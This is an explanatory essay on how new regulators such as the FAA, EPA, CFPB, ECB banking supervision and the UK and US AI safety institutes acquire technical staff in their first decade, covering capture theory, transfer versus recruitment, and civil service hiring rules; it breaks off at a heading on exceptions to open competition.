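# How new regulatory agencies acquire technical staff and expertise in their first decade

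## Why new regulators start out knowing less than the firms they oversee

A regulatory agency is a public body that a legislature sets up to control one area of economic or social life, such as air travel, banking or pollution. In the United States the modern form dates from 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to oversee the railroads. *Regulatory Agencies* describes these bodies as combining the powers to make rules, decide disputes and run services, which constitutions usually keep separate, and as employing specialists who develop the knowledge that complex laws require.

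A new agency usually knows less about an industry than the firms it oversees, because most of the people who understand the industry already work in it, often for more than a government pays. The agency has to hire from the same labour market while its first legal deadlines approach. It needs technical staff, meaning employees whose jobs require specialist knowledge of the regulated technology or market, such as engineers, scientists, examiners and economists. It finds these people, or fails to, in its first decade, counted from the day it opens or receives its powers, whichever comes first.

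### What the work requires

Most regulators do some mix of writing rules, licensing products or firms, inspecting, and enforcing. Each job requires a different kind of knowledge, as aircraft certification shows.

Under US rules, a new airliner's wing must withstand, for three seconds, one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service. Choosing that factor well took engineers who knew how structures break, how rough the air gets and what extra weight costs an airline. Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator, certifies a design, someone must also judge whether the manufacturer's load calculations and test plan would expose a weak part, which requires knowing roughly what the manufacturer's own stress analysts know. Factory inspectors need different skills, such as spotting a badly drilled fastener hole or a panel that cured at the wrong temperature.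 And if the company builds wings that depart from the approved design, the agency's lawyers need an expert who can explain to a judge why the departure matters.

The manufacturer already has all of these people. It has also spent years on this one aircraft, while the regulator sees mainly the documents and tests that the manufacturer shows it. The information gap is the difference between what a firm knows about its own product and what its regulator knows.

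*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, attributes the "large insight gaps" around advanced AI to competitive pressure, legal issues and safety concerns as well as technical difficulty. Most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the leading companies, and no one outside them, including governments, could verify the results.

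Governments do have some knowledge that firms lack. The same paper notes that only they can run tests that use very sensitive national security information, and that competition law and trade secrecy limit what rival firms tell each other. A public body that sees several firms' products can therefore learn things that no single firm knows. But it takes time to build up that view, so a new agency doesn't have this advantage in its first year.

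### Capture and the revolving door

Regulatory capture means that a regulator's decisions come to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. People use the term loosely, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, apply it only when regulation moves repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To establish capture in this sense, a critic must give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy shifted away from it, and prove that the industry worked to cause the shift. The closest American case Carpenter and Moss can find is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former regulator of airline routes and fares, and they consider the proof incomplete even there.

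On that test, an agency that accepts a firm's figures because it employs nobody who can check them is ignorant rather than captured, unless the firm is deliberately exploiting the weakness. Ignorance and capture can lead to the same lenient decision, but they call for different remedies. The obvious remedy for ignorance is to hire someone who can check the figures.

Carpenter and Moss also classify capture by how much it harms the public. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and a new agency. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common.

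The revolving door is the movement of staff, in either direction, between a regulator and the firms it regulates. It brings knowledge into an agency, but critics suspect it can also lead to capture. James Kwak, a law professor who contributed to the same volume, proposes that capture can happen without a bribe or the promise of a job, when regulators come to identify with the people they regulate, defer to high-status executives, or avoid conflict with people they meet every week. He calls this cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss would still want evidence that the firms intended this effect.

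A new agency has an ordinary reason to stay on friendly terms with industry. Reiss (2014) argues that the word "capture" stigmatises a useful relationship, because industry usually has information that nobody else has and gives it more readily to a friendly regulator. If Reiss is right, an agency with few experts of its own learns less when it is strict, because it offends the firms that are its main source of facts.

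### Do agencies start out zealous and then decline?

*Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), by the political scientist Marver Bernstein, gives the best-known account of how regulators age. It divides a commission's life into four phases, which Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, lists as "gestation", "youth", "maturity: the process of devitalization" and "old age: debility and decline". The young commission is zealous but inexperienced. Later the public loses interest, and the commission comes to see things as the industry does. On this account, a new agency would have a few eager years to build its staff's expertise before it began to decline.

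Part of the inspiration came from an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). Olney wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will be inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it records only a prediction by one observer with a stake in the matter, about a commission that was then five years old.

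The ICC's later history does not fit the prediction well. The historian Albro Martin argued that in the decade after the Hepburn Act of 1906, the commission was so strict with the railroads that it starved them of capital and set off their long decline. McCraw (1975), in *Regulation in America*, thought Martin gave too little weight to competition from trucks, cars and electric railways. They disagreed about how much damage the ICC did, but a commission strict enough to prompt that dispute had not become deferential by the time it was about twenty to thirty years old. The Hepburn Act had also strengthened its control over rates, so a new law may matter more than an agency's age.

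Historians have also challenged the premises of capture theory. Novak (2014), in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, argues that the theory rests on a short and outmoded history of American regulation. The reformers who built the commissions knew that private interests corrupt public bodies, and they designed many of their laws to control that corruption. Posner objects to the metaphor of an agency's youth and old age because it suggests a process that happens inside the agency by itself, whereas Bernstein describes outside firms overpowering it.

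In 1927, its first year, the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. Later writers described this as a gift to existing stations, but that well-known account has not held up well. Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* summarises a review of the record by David Moss and Jonathan Decker, who found that radio engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose frequencies. Broadcasters themselves were split, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion.

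There is less statistical evidence. Weingast (1978) compared the budgets Congress gave several agencies with the predictions of rival theories. The study found that groups other than producers also had influence, in a pattern that ruled out the life-cycle theory, though Weingast called the results tentative.

Apparent signs of ageing in an agency can have other causes. Wallach reports that Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer attribute the swings between lax and strict mine safety enforcement to which party holds the presidency and how recently miners have died. American Heritage's *The Regulatory Agencies* suggests that early commissions seemed to fail partly because their sponsors had expected too much of them.

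A new agency should not plan around Bernstein's timetable, which generalises from a few commissions and does not fit the one it relies on most. A less famous remark of Bernstein's is more useful here. *The Regulatory Process*, a later article, noted that everyone took expertise to be the great advantage of regulation by commission without testing whether the commissions had any expertise.

### Complexity and dependence

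In *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, the political scientist Nolan McCarty (2014) starts from the subject matter instead of the agency's age. He places the question in the debate after the 2007 financial crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up the big banks, and opponents wanted government to stay out. A middle group wanted to keep the industry's basic structure and give regulators more powers and more capacity to watch it. This approach, which depends on regulators being able to acquire that capacity, largely won in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

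McCarty argues that the harder an industry is to understand, the more its regulator depends on it for knowledge, and the more the firms can in effect dictate terms. The firms gain from knowing more than the regulator does, and Wallach's summary calls these gains "expertise rents".

Some invented figures show how such a gain can arise. Suppose a firm proposes a safety rule that would cost it £2 million and prevent £25 million of harm, a net benefit of £23 million. A stricter rule would cost the firm £10 million and prevent £40 million of harm, a net benefit of £30 million, but only the firm knows this. If the agency would have to spend £9 million to discover the stricter rule, the £7 million improvement is not worth the search, so it sensibly accepts the firm's proposal. The firm saves £8 million by knowing more. Complexity raises the cost of such a search, but technical staff can reduce it.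 If the agency had engineers who could find the stricter rule for £3 million, the search would be worthwhile and the firm would lose its advantage.

McCarty's later article, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), models a harder case, in which the agency can learn only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself. As policy becomes more complex, outcomes move closer to what the firm prefers. When the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm also puts less into regulating itself, for fear that the agency will use what it learns against the firm. This is close to Reiss's point about friendly regulators, and it helps explain the 2014 chapter's result that a legislature acting in its own interest may prefer an agency that sympathises with the industry.

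These conclusions are deduced from assumptions, and Wallach doubts two of the assumptions in the 2014 chapter: that a regulator can always buy accurate knowledge if it spends enough, and that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. Both are harder to defend for AI. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology warned that capabilities may emerge unexpectedly, that evaluators may underestimate them, and that testing may never establish their limits. If the firm is also partly ignorant, a regulator that relies on the firm's answer can be wrong in a direction nobody intended.

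A regulator's dependence on a firm also does less harm when the firm wants roughly what the public wants. Bernstein observed that no company wants to build an unsafe nuclear reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine, but a company under pressure from a competitor may still accept more risk than the public would.

McCarty's account seems the better guide to a young agency, mainly because it identifies something the agency can change. The 2017 article assumes that the regulator has no independent way to learn, which stops being true if the agency recruits people who have done the work or runs its own tests. The record of real agencies would show whether new ones manage this.

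### Seven agencies and what they can show

| Body | Opened | Main powers | Specialists it needs most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAA (United States) | 1958, as the Federal Aviation Agency | Writes safety rules; certifies aircraft, pilots and airlines; inspects; penalises; also runs air traffic control | Aeronautical engineers, test pilots, manufacturing and maintenance inspectors |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, United States) | 1970 | Sets pollution limits; registers pesticides; issues permits; inspects; enforces | Chemists, toxicologists, environmental engineers |
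| CFPB (United States) | 2011 | Writes consumer finance rules; examines large banks and some other lenders; enforces | Bank examiners, economists, consumer finance lawyers |
| European Central Bank (ECB) banking supervision | 2014 | Grants and withdraws euro-area bank licences; directly supervises the largest banks; fines | Bank supervisors, specialists in risk models |
| AI Security Institute (AISI, United Kingdom) | 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | Tests models and advises; cannot compel firms | Machine learning researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts |
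| CAISSI (United States) | 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | Tests models and advises; cannot compel firms | Machine learning researchers, measurement and security experts |
| EU AI Office | 2024; enforcement powers set for August 2026 | Demands information; evaluates models; requires changes; fines through the European Commission | Machine learning engineers, model evaluators, lawyers |

AISI and CAISI test AI models and advise governments, but they are not regulators and cannot make a firm hand over a model, change it or keep it off the market. AISI's founding paper stated that the institute "is not a regulator". The institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions, and it would set up voluntary channels for sharing information.

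The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a division of the US Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes vehicles, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the centre, and in September 2026 President Trump asked the leading ones for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The two institutes are therefore cases of capacity building. They can show how a government obtains scarce experts, but they provide very little evidence of how those experts fare when they have to refuse a company something it wants.

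The EU AI Office is a regulator. Its powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different uses, are due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The office can demand technical documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to source code. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the limit for withholding information or access is 1% or €7.5 million.

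Those powers address the information gap directly, but the regulator still needs people who can understand what the provider sends. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. The Commission's team for large online platforms had an easier start, with more staff and years of experience in competition cases.

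All seven bodies had to compete with private firms for specialists, and each has left some public record of its efforts. The four older regulators need quite different kinds of expertise, and the three AI bodies recruit from the newest and probably the most expensive labour market.

Choosing cases this way has drawbacks. Auditors and reporters write most about agencies in trouble, so the record probably looks worse than the average agency's experience. All four older regulators survived their first ten years, so the cases provide no evidence about what happens when a legislature abolishes a regulator early. Four of the seven agencies are American, one is British and two belong to the European Union, so they provide little evidence about countries where government posts are among the best technical jobs. Seven cases are also too few to establish how often a given hiring method works, or to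 separate its effect from those of the budget and the job market at the time. The AI bodies have the shortest records, since their first decades run until 2033 or 2034.

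## Finding the founding staff by transfer or by new recruitment

A government can staff a new agency by moving existing units into it, along with their files and unfinished work, or the agency can advertise posts and hire. Most agencies do some of both, and the founding law largely fixes the proportions before the agency has a head.

The FAA and the EPA opened mainly with transferred units. The CFPB combined volunteers from older regulators with outside recruits. The ECB hired about a thousand people and relied on national supervisors for most of the work on individual banks. AISI recruited most of its specialists from outside government, because no ministry had a unit that did the work.

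A transferred engineer or examiner already knows the rules and the regulated firms, but brings the old employer's procedures and perhaps its allegiances. A recruit from outside government may know the current technology better, but has to learn how government works.

### Taking over whole units

Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August 1958, after a series of midair collisions and with jet airliners about to enter service. The act required the FAA to start work 60 days after its first administrator took office. Elwood Quesada, a retired Air Force general, took office on 1 November, and the agency opened on 31 December.

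The FAA could not have recruited an air traffic control workforce in two months. According to its official history, the agency took over the organisation and functions of its predecessor, the Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), and kept its six regions. It also took over a research centre in Atlantic City from another federal body, the Airways Modernization Board.

The CAA had 25,805 employees in June 1958, according to *Employment in FAA and Predecessor Agencies*, a table of year-end staff numbers. The FAA had 33,755 in June 1959, 42,958 in June 1961 and 46,825 in June 1968. Part of the increase from 1958 to 1959 may reflect a change in counting, since the figures from 1959 include temporary employees and military personnel on loan. Staff numbers had also been growing before the FAA existed, from 15,067 at the CAA in 1954.

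Most of these people ran the air traffic system and had no regulatory role. In January 1961 the agency had about 40,000 employees and operated 9,500 navigation and traffic control facilities, including 228 airport towers. Only one of its four main bureaus, flight standards, certified pilots, aircraft and airlines. The official history does not give the number of engineers there, but their organisation dated back to a federal Aeronautics Branch that had 234 people in 1927. A manufacturer seeking approval for a new design in January 1959 probably dealt with the same engineers as a month earlier.

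The FAA also inherited the CAA's rulebook. Some of its safety standards for flight operations, maintenance and pilots were decades old, and updating them was one of Quesada's first big tasks. The transferred workforce could keep the existing system running from the first day, but it did not supply everything the jet age required. For advanced experiments in automated traffic control, the agency gave a contract worth nearly $6 million to the MITRE Corporation, a research institution that had grown out of a university laboratory.

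The FAA absorbed one large organisation, whereas the EPA had to combine 15 units that had never worked together. Wisman (1985), in *EPA History (1970-1985)*, lists where they came from:

| Previous home | Work that moved to the EPA |
| --- | --- |
| Department of Health, Education, and Welfare | Air, solid waste, water hygiene, radiological health, limits on pesticide residues |
| Department of the Interior | Water quality, review of pesticide labels |
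| Department of Agriculture | Pesticide registration |
| Atomic Energy Commission and Federal Radiation Council | Radiation protection standards |

Until then, three departments had shared pesticide oversight, so the merger brought together specialists who had handled different parts of the same problem. It also separated some colleagues, because President Nixon's message to Congress, which the American Presidency Project reproduces, moved only portions of the health department's Bureau of Radiological Health. The department kept the work on radiation from consumer products.

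The EPA could act quickly because it had staff who already knew the cases. Within days of taking office in December 1970, its first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, told Atlanta, Detroit and Cleveland to stop alleged water pollution violations within 180 days or face a possible federal suit. A month after pesticide registration moved to the agency, he announced plans to cancel all remaining registrations of the insecticide DDT, which covered about 320 products. The agency was in its second month and could hardly have opened such a case if it still had to recruit its toxicologists. After seven months of hearings with 125 witnesses, he cancelled the remaining crop uses in June 1972.

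The Department of Agriculture existed largely to serve farmers, and its pesticide staff might have brought that outlook to the new agency. If they did, it did not stop Ruckelshaus, the new administrator, from changing course on DDT. But the case is weak evidence about what the staff themselves thought, because the final decision was his and the department had already cancelled DDT registrations for some food crops and livestock.

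Merging these units into one agency took longer. Wisman writes that employees were used to four different sets of policies and procedures, and credits Ruckelshaus with bringing "relative order out of the resulting chaos" over several years. *The Environmental Protection Agency*, a retrospective on the early years, recounts that headquarters staff worked at several sites around Washington and that Ruckelshaus had to rent a cinema for his first meeting with all of them.

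Some of the old divisions lasted. In April 1974 the EPA reorganised its joint office for air and water programmes and gave each field its own assistant administrator. That year the National Academy of Sciences, the General Accounting Office and others criticised the agency's research office, partly for failing to coordinate its work with the needs of the rest of the agency. Wisman attributes this partly to congressional oversight of the research, which was divided among several committees. Congress also passed separate laws for air, water, pesticides and waste, so the separate staffs reflected the law as well as employees' habits.

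The EPA's staffing table lists the equivalent of 4,084 full-time employees for fiscal year 1970. That year ended in June, before the agency opened, so the figure presumably counts people in the programmes that later moved to it. The total was 5,744 in fiscal 1971, 8,358 in 1972, 10,438 in 1975 and 13,078 in 1980. Almost all the agency's founding staff came by transfer, but its workforce grew by nearly half in fiscal 1972, its first full year, and by 1980 more than half its posts were new.

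This growth was planned. In EPA's *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970* (1970), the president expected the agency to develop expertise in neglected subjects such as noise and to house programmes that did not yet exist. But John Quarles, the EPA's first general counsel, estimated in 1980 that its workforce had roughly doubled while its responsibilities had grown by a factor of 20, as quoted by the Center for Progressive Reform. The staffing table confirms the doubling. The factor of 20 is an insider's impression, though GAO's *Adequacy of EPA's Budgetary and Manpower Resources in Carrying Out Its Mission* (1978) also concluded that staff and money had to increase to keep pace with the new laws.

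Transferred units arrive with the number of staff and the skills their old duties required. When the founding law, or laws passed soon after it, add new duties, the agency has to recruit for them while still merging the transferred units.

### Mixing transferred staff with recruits

The Treasury Department had a year to set up the CFPB, from 21 July 2010, when President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, to 21 July 2011, when the bureau opened. According to the CFPB's *Developing our human capital* (2011), the team spent much of that year on administrative systems and structure. It began building a personnel office in October, chose a payroll system in December and settled the bureau's structure in January. The bureau could not hire under its own authority until February 2011. Throughout the year, it was negotiating with six agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance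 Corporation, over which functions and people would move to the bureau.

Unlike the EPA, the CFPB could choose its transferees. More than 1,300 people at the six agencies expressed interest. The CFPB had made 349 offers by 30 June 2011, according to *Review of CFPB Implementation Planning Activities* (2011) by the Federal Reserve and Treasury Offices of Inspector General. By then 172 people had accepted, and others had yet to reply. To make the move less risky, the law let transferees keep their old employer's benefits for a year.

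The bureau opened with almost 500 employees. The CFPB's *Growing our Human Capital* (2012) reports 663 employees at the end of September 2011, 232 of whom (35%) had come through the formal transfers. The total reached 1,014 in November 2012, which was behind the original plan. The inspectors general recorded that plan as more than 1,200 employees by the end of the year. The bureau had 1,419 employees by September 2014, according to *Growing Our Human Capital* (2014).

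After the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's first year, 39% of its workforce had come from outside government. Another 19% came from a group of federal financial regulators, 7% from the Federal Reserve, 33% from other federal agencies and 2% from state and local government. HousingWire reported that Raj Date, who was running the bureau in late 2011, told Congress that many employees came from the consumer protection divisions of state and federal regulators. That is plausible for the federal regulators, but state regulators can have supplied at most 2% of the workforce. The percentages cover all staff, including lawyers, technologists and complaint handlers, so the proportion of former regulators among the bank examiners may have been much higher.

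The transfers helped most with work that the older regulators were already doing. Within months of the CFPB's opening, Date told Congress that its examiners were at work inside large banks. The older regulators had sent the bureau substantial supervisory information, which it used to plan its first examinations. The bureau also arranged to store its records temporarily on a computer system belonging to one of them, the Office of Thrift Supervision.

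The CFPB had to launch a new federal programme to supervise payday lenders, mortgage companies and other firms that are not banks. It collected data from state regulators and did its own research on these industries, but it could not begin most of this supervision until Richard Cordray became director in January 2012, because the law withheld several of its new powers until it had a director. Transferring examiners could therefore close the information gap much sooner for banks than for nonbank firms, which federal regulators had watched least.

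Examiners from several agencies and from private firms also needed a common standard. Bank regulators usually set one through a commission, a formal qualification showing that an examiner has the training and skill to do the full job. In March 2014, more than two and a half years after the CFPB opened, the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2014) was still asking it to finish its commissioning programme and to adopt a consistent way of assigning staff to examinations across its regions. The bureau reported in December 2014 that it had finalised the programme. Rapid growth in several cities at once would have caused some of this inconsistency even if every examiner had come from the same employer.

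The ECB's mix of staff was different because most of the people it relied on never joined it. National authorities supervised the euro area's banks until November 2014, when the ECB took direct responsibility for the most important ones. The European Court of Auditors' *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016) describes two parallel efforts to staff the new system.

The ECB found some of its banking supervision staff through ordinary recruitment, which began in 2013. Its 113 calls for staff attracted 25,000 applicants. By the end of 2014 it had filled about 85% of 1,073 approved posts (roughly 910 people), and a year later about 96% of all approved posts. In Agence Europe's *Court of Auditors highlights lack of staff for European banking supervisor* (2016), Neven Mates, who led the audit, said the set-up took only 13 months. The auditors compared a sample of recruits' CVs with their job requirements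 and judged them to have the necessary skills, although the ECB did not check references systematically until December 2015. The European Parliament, in a resolution summarised by Parltrack, praised the staff's mix of competences and cultures but thought the ECB could improve its contracting practices.

The other effort concerned the joint supervisory teams, each of which supervises one major bank. A coordinator and other ECB employees work with staff of the national authorities, who stay in their own authorities' offices and on their payrolls. In March 2016 the teams had the equivalent of 455 full-time ECB staff and 846 full-time national staff, so the national authorities employed about 65% of the people supervising these banks day to day.

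The ECB had wanted national authorities to supply three quarters of the staff, a ratio for which the auditors could find no stated reason. It had budgeted for 403 posts of its own, so the national authorities would have had to provide 1,209. In a survey in October 2013 they reported 1,005. The figure fell to 834 in June 2014, at least partly because the first count had included inspectors and model specialists who belonged under other headings. By January 2015 it was 801. When the supervisory board discussed the shortfall, some national members objected that they had never promised anything and had only answered a survey about how many people were doing the work.

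In September 2015 the board's chair wrote to 12 national authorities asking for more staff, and only six agreed to the full request. In the letters, the chair estimated that the system had about 60% of the capacity per bank that US supervisors had for ongoing supervision. The ECB could reject people whom the national authorities proposed, but it had no procedure for judging them, and the 12 authorities that answered the auditors' questionnaire all reported that it had never rejected one of their candidates.

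Relying on national supervisors preserved their knowledge of the banks, the local law and the language, and it avoided a gap in supervision while the ECB hired. But one purpose of central supervision was to loosen the ties between governments and their countries' banks. In most teams for the largest banks, at least 70% of the staff came from the bank's home country. The ECB tried to balance this by choosing coordinators from other countries, though 18 of 123 shared a home country with their bank. On-site inspections changed even less, with ECB staff leading 29 of the 235 carried out up to October 2015.

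National team members also had two bosses. The coordinator gave them instructions about the bank, while their own authority appraised them and could move them to other work. Only a third of the authorities that answered the auditors considered the ECB's feedback when appraising staff. In some teams, national and ECB members each put the same question to specialists at their own institutions, which duplicated work and delayed decisions. An internal ECB review nevertheless described collaboration within the teams as generally good. Most of the auditors' evidence concerns how the ECB organised the work, and the ECB withheld many of the documents that would have shown how well the teams supervised banks.

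The ECB made a planning mistake similar to the EPA's. It estimated its staffing needs from the number of people national authorities had used before, although it intended to supervise more intrusively and had to harmonise rules across 19 countries. Four months after the start, the two departments that supervised the banks asked for 117 more posts.

### Recruiting where no unit exists

When the UK government set up its Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, it had no existing group of model testers to transfer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the taskforce the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. In November 2023 the government turned it into a permanent institute inside the same department. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, reports more than 100 technical staff, who have worked in industry, universities and non-profit laboratories.

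Its leaders came from the places where it wanted to recruit. Ian Hogarth, the chair, is a technology investor and entrepreneur. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, sits on the advisory board.

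The founders could offer such people several things that a normal civil service post does not. The institute describes itself as a "startup in the government", with backing from the prime minister's office and £66 million a year. Its researchers have priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion and can test leading models before release. That access may be the most unusual attraction, because universities and individual companies usually can't offer it. Pay and special hiring rules also affect whether people join, but they would not have made the work itself interesting.

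The institute's description does not show which of these attractions persuaded anyone, but the first senior appointments probably made the later ones easier. A researcher who leaves a leading laboratory for an untested government body risks finding that the work is mostly administrative, or that nobody there can judge it. A chief scientist with a known record makes both outcomes less likely. Senior researchers also know who is good in their field and can approach those people directly, while an ordinary civil service recruiter may not recognise a strong candidate's work. But the money and the access to models came at the same time as the senior appointments, so this one case does not show how much the appointments contributed.

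Some of AISI's staff came from elsewhere in government. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and others came from the prime minister's office and the security services. According to the founding paper, tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons would draw heavily on experts inside and outside government. A machine learning researcher can measure how well a model answers questions about a pathogen, but may need a government specialist to judge whether the answers would help an attacker.

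Recruits from OpenAI or Google DeepMind may also bring a risk of cultural capture, since they may keep friends there and share their former colleagues' assumptions. AISI is not a regulator, so its record is not enough to determine whether this matters.

### Choosing between the routes

| Regulator | First count after opening | Later count | Where the founding staff came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
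| FAA | 33,755 (June 1959) | 46,825 (June 1968) | Mainly one predecessor agency |
| EPA | 5,744 (fiscal 1971) | 13,078 (fiscal 1980) | 15 units from several departments |
| CFPB | 663 (September 2011) | 1,419 (September 2014) | About one-third formal transferees, two-thirds other hires |
| ECB banking supervision | About 910 (end of 2014) | About 96% of approved posts filled (end of 2015) | Open recruitment, with national staff working alongside |

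Transfer put people to work fastest. The FAA opened with a functioning organisation 130 days after its founding law, while the CFPB took a year to reach almost 500 people. Recruitment can also be fast, as it was at the ECB, but the ECB had two advantages that most new agencies lack: thousands of people in Europe already did nearly the same job, and the national authorities kept supervising banks while it hired.

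Transferred staff also had deeper knowledge of existing firms and cases. They knew less about work the old agencies had not done, such as supervising non-bank lenders. A founder can predict these gaps fairly well by marking each duty in the new law that an existing unit already performs. The remaining duties need recruits, and the agency should budget for them separately instead of scaling up its predecessors' headcount, as the ECB did.

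Neither route produces staff without attachments. Transferred staff may stay loyal to a former department or home country, and recruits from industry may stay loyal to a former employer or professional circle. A new leader can also be close to industry, wherever the staff came from. According to the FAA's history, Quesada acted on the proficiency of airline pilots partly at the urging of the president of American Airlines, and the agency soon barred pilots aged 60 or over from scheduled airline flights. The FAA gave medical reasons for the rule, and one episode does not establish capture, but inherited staff had no obvious role in this one.

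A founder's ability to repair internal divisions depends heavily on who employs the staff. CFPB transferees became CFPB employees, so the bureau could set one qualification for all its examiners, though this took more than three years. The EPA's administrators could reorganize departments. The ECB had formal authority over the daily work of the national staff in its teams, but that did not make up for its inability to promote, discipline or reassign them. An agency that has to borrow staff would do better to have the founding law set how many it gets and who controls their appraisals, because afterwards it can only request these terms.

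Taking over a whole unit suits work that cannot stop, such as air traffic control, especially when one organisation already does most of it. If the work is spread across several departments, as it was for the EPA, the new agency needs common procedures early on, and preferably a shared building, or the old units will keep working separately. A government that distrusts the old unit's record can still transfer the staff and replace the leadership, as the DDT decision suggests, but it should not expect new leaders to supply technical skills that the staff lack.

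A mix of transfers and new recruits suits a regulator whose duties are partly old and partly new. For a small agency, the CFPB's version looks better than the EPA's, because interested staff volunteered and the bureau decided whom to invite. It also takes longer, and it needs a host like the Treasury to run payroll, negotiate with the agencies supplying staff and hire the first managers. Those agencies lose some of their best people, which matters more when the new body still depends on them, as the ECB does.

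Recruiting an entirely new staff makes sense when no existing public body does the work. It is easier if the agency can start small and add people as it learns what it needs. AISI could do this because no company needed its permission to sell a product. But a regulator that must decide licence applications from its first day would need either a later start date for its powers or some experienced staff on loan.

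## Hiring specialists under civil service rules

Recruits from outside government normally enter a new agency through open competition. The agency advertises a post, anyone eligible can apply, and the best-qualified candidate gets the job. Under the spoils system, US federal jobs went largely to people with the right party or personal connections. The Pendleton Act of 1883 based hiring on qualifications instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) counts about 1.2 million federal employees in competitive posts in September 2024. In Britain, a Civil Service Commission has protected appointment on merit since 1855.

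Regulators particularly need the protection of civil service rules. If a minister could appoint anyone, a firm might lobby for a friendly inspector as well as a friendly rule. Open competition also gives good applicants a chance even if nobody in the agency knows them.

Civil service hiring procedure works best for a familiar job with many qualified applicants who can wait. When only a few hundred people can do the work, most of them already have good jobs, and some will accept another offer before the agency finishes ranking its applicants.

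### The normal route in the United States

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets the rules for competitive federal posts, and each agency runs its own competitions. A typical appointment goes through these steps:

1. The agency approves the vacancy. Since October 2025, this has required the consent of a strategic hiring committee in each agency.
2. Personnel staff analyse the job to list its tasks and the skills it needs. They can often reuse an old analysis, but not for a post unlike any other in the agency, and a new regulator has many of those.
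3. The agency advertises on USAJOBS, the federal jobs website. The announcement must cover 18 items, and for all but the most junior grades it includes four essay questions, one of them about advancing the president's executive orders.
4. After the closing date, personnel staff remove ineligible applicants and assess the qualifications of the rest.
5. They rank the qualified applicants and send the hiring manager the names of those above a cut-off score, with some preference for military veterans.
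6. The manager interviews some of them, chooses one and makes an offer.
7. The agency completes its checks, and the recruit starts work.

Federal hiring took an average of 101 days in fiscal 2024, according to OPM data reported by the government technology news site MeriTalk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) divides the total into 55 days from the hiring request to an accepted offer and 46 days from acceptance to the first day at work. The Trump administration's Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 set a target of under 80 days, and OPM told agencies to report their progress monthly.

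These averages cover every kind of federal job, so the averages for engineers or economists could be quite different. Agencies may also measure the time inconsistently. Newhouse (2026), in *The watchdog gets watched*, reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits other agencies, had left some data out of its own fiscal 2024 figures and had been inconsistent about when it counted hiring as having begun.

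Competitive hiring has been poor at identifying expertise. According to the Federation of American Scientists, agencies assessed applicants for 90% of openly advertised competitive posts solely through a résumé review by personnel staff and a questionnaire in which applicants rated themselves. A toxicologist who rates herself modestly can rank below a weaker applicant who claims top marks throughout. Since May 2025, agencies have had to use at least one technical or alternative assessment, and they generally can't rank applicants by self-assessment. That should help, but a new agency may not yet employ anyone who can set and mark a good technical test. The rules allow it to buy one from private experts.

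These steps don't help when the government stops hiring. President Trump froze most civilian recruitment in January 2025 and later extended the freeze to mid-October. In February 2025, he also ordered a plan to limit agencies to one hire for every four employees who left. An established agency can rely on its existing staff for a while, but a new one may not yet have enough people to do so.

### The normal route in Britain

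A British department follows a similar sequence. It approves the post, writes the selection criteria and advertises. A panel sifts the applications, interviews a shortlist and ranks the candidates who meet the standard, and the department offers the job to the one at the top. Between the offer and the start date, it carries out identity, right-to-work and security checks. A civil service commissioner chairs the panel for the most senior externally advertised posts.

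The National Audit Office's *Civil service workforce* (2023) put the average time to hire across departments at 100 calendar days, counted from the job advertisement. The American count starts earlier, with the manager's request, so the similar totals do not mean the two systems are equally fast.

British interviewers often expect applicants to structure their answers as a situation, a task, an action and a result. A researcher from a university or a technology company may never have seen this format. On its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the AI Security Institute tells candidates for non-technical posts that they need not use the format.

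### Exceptions to open competition

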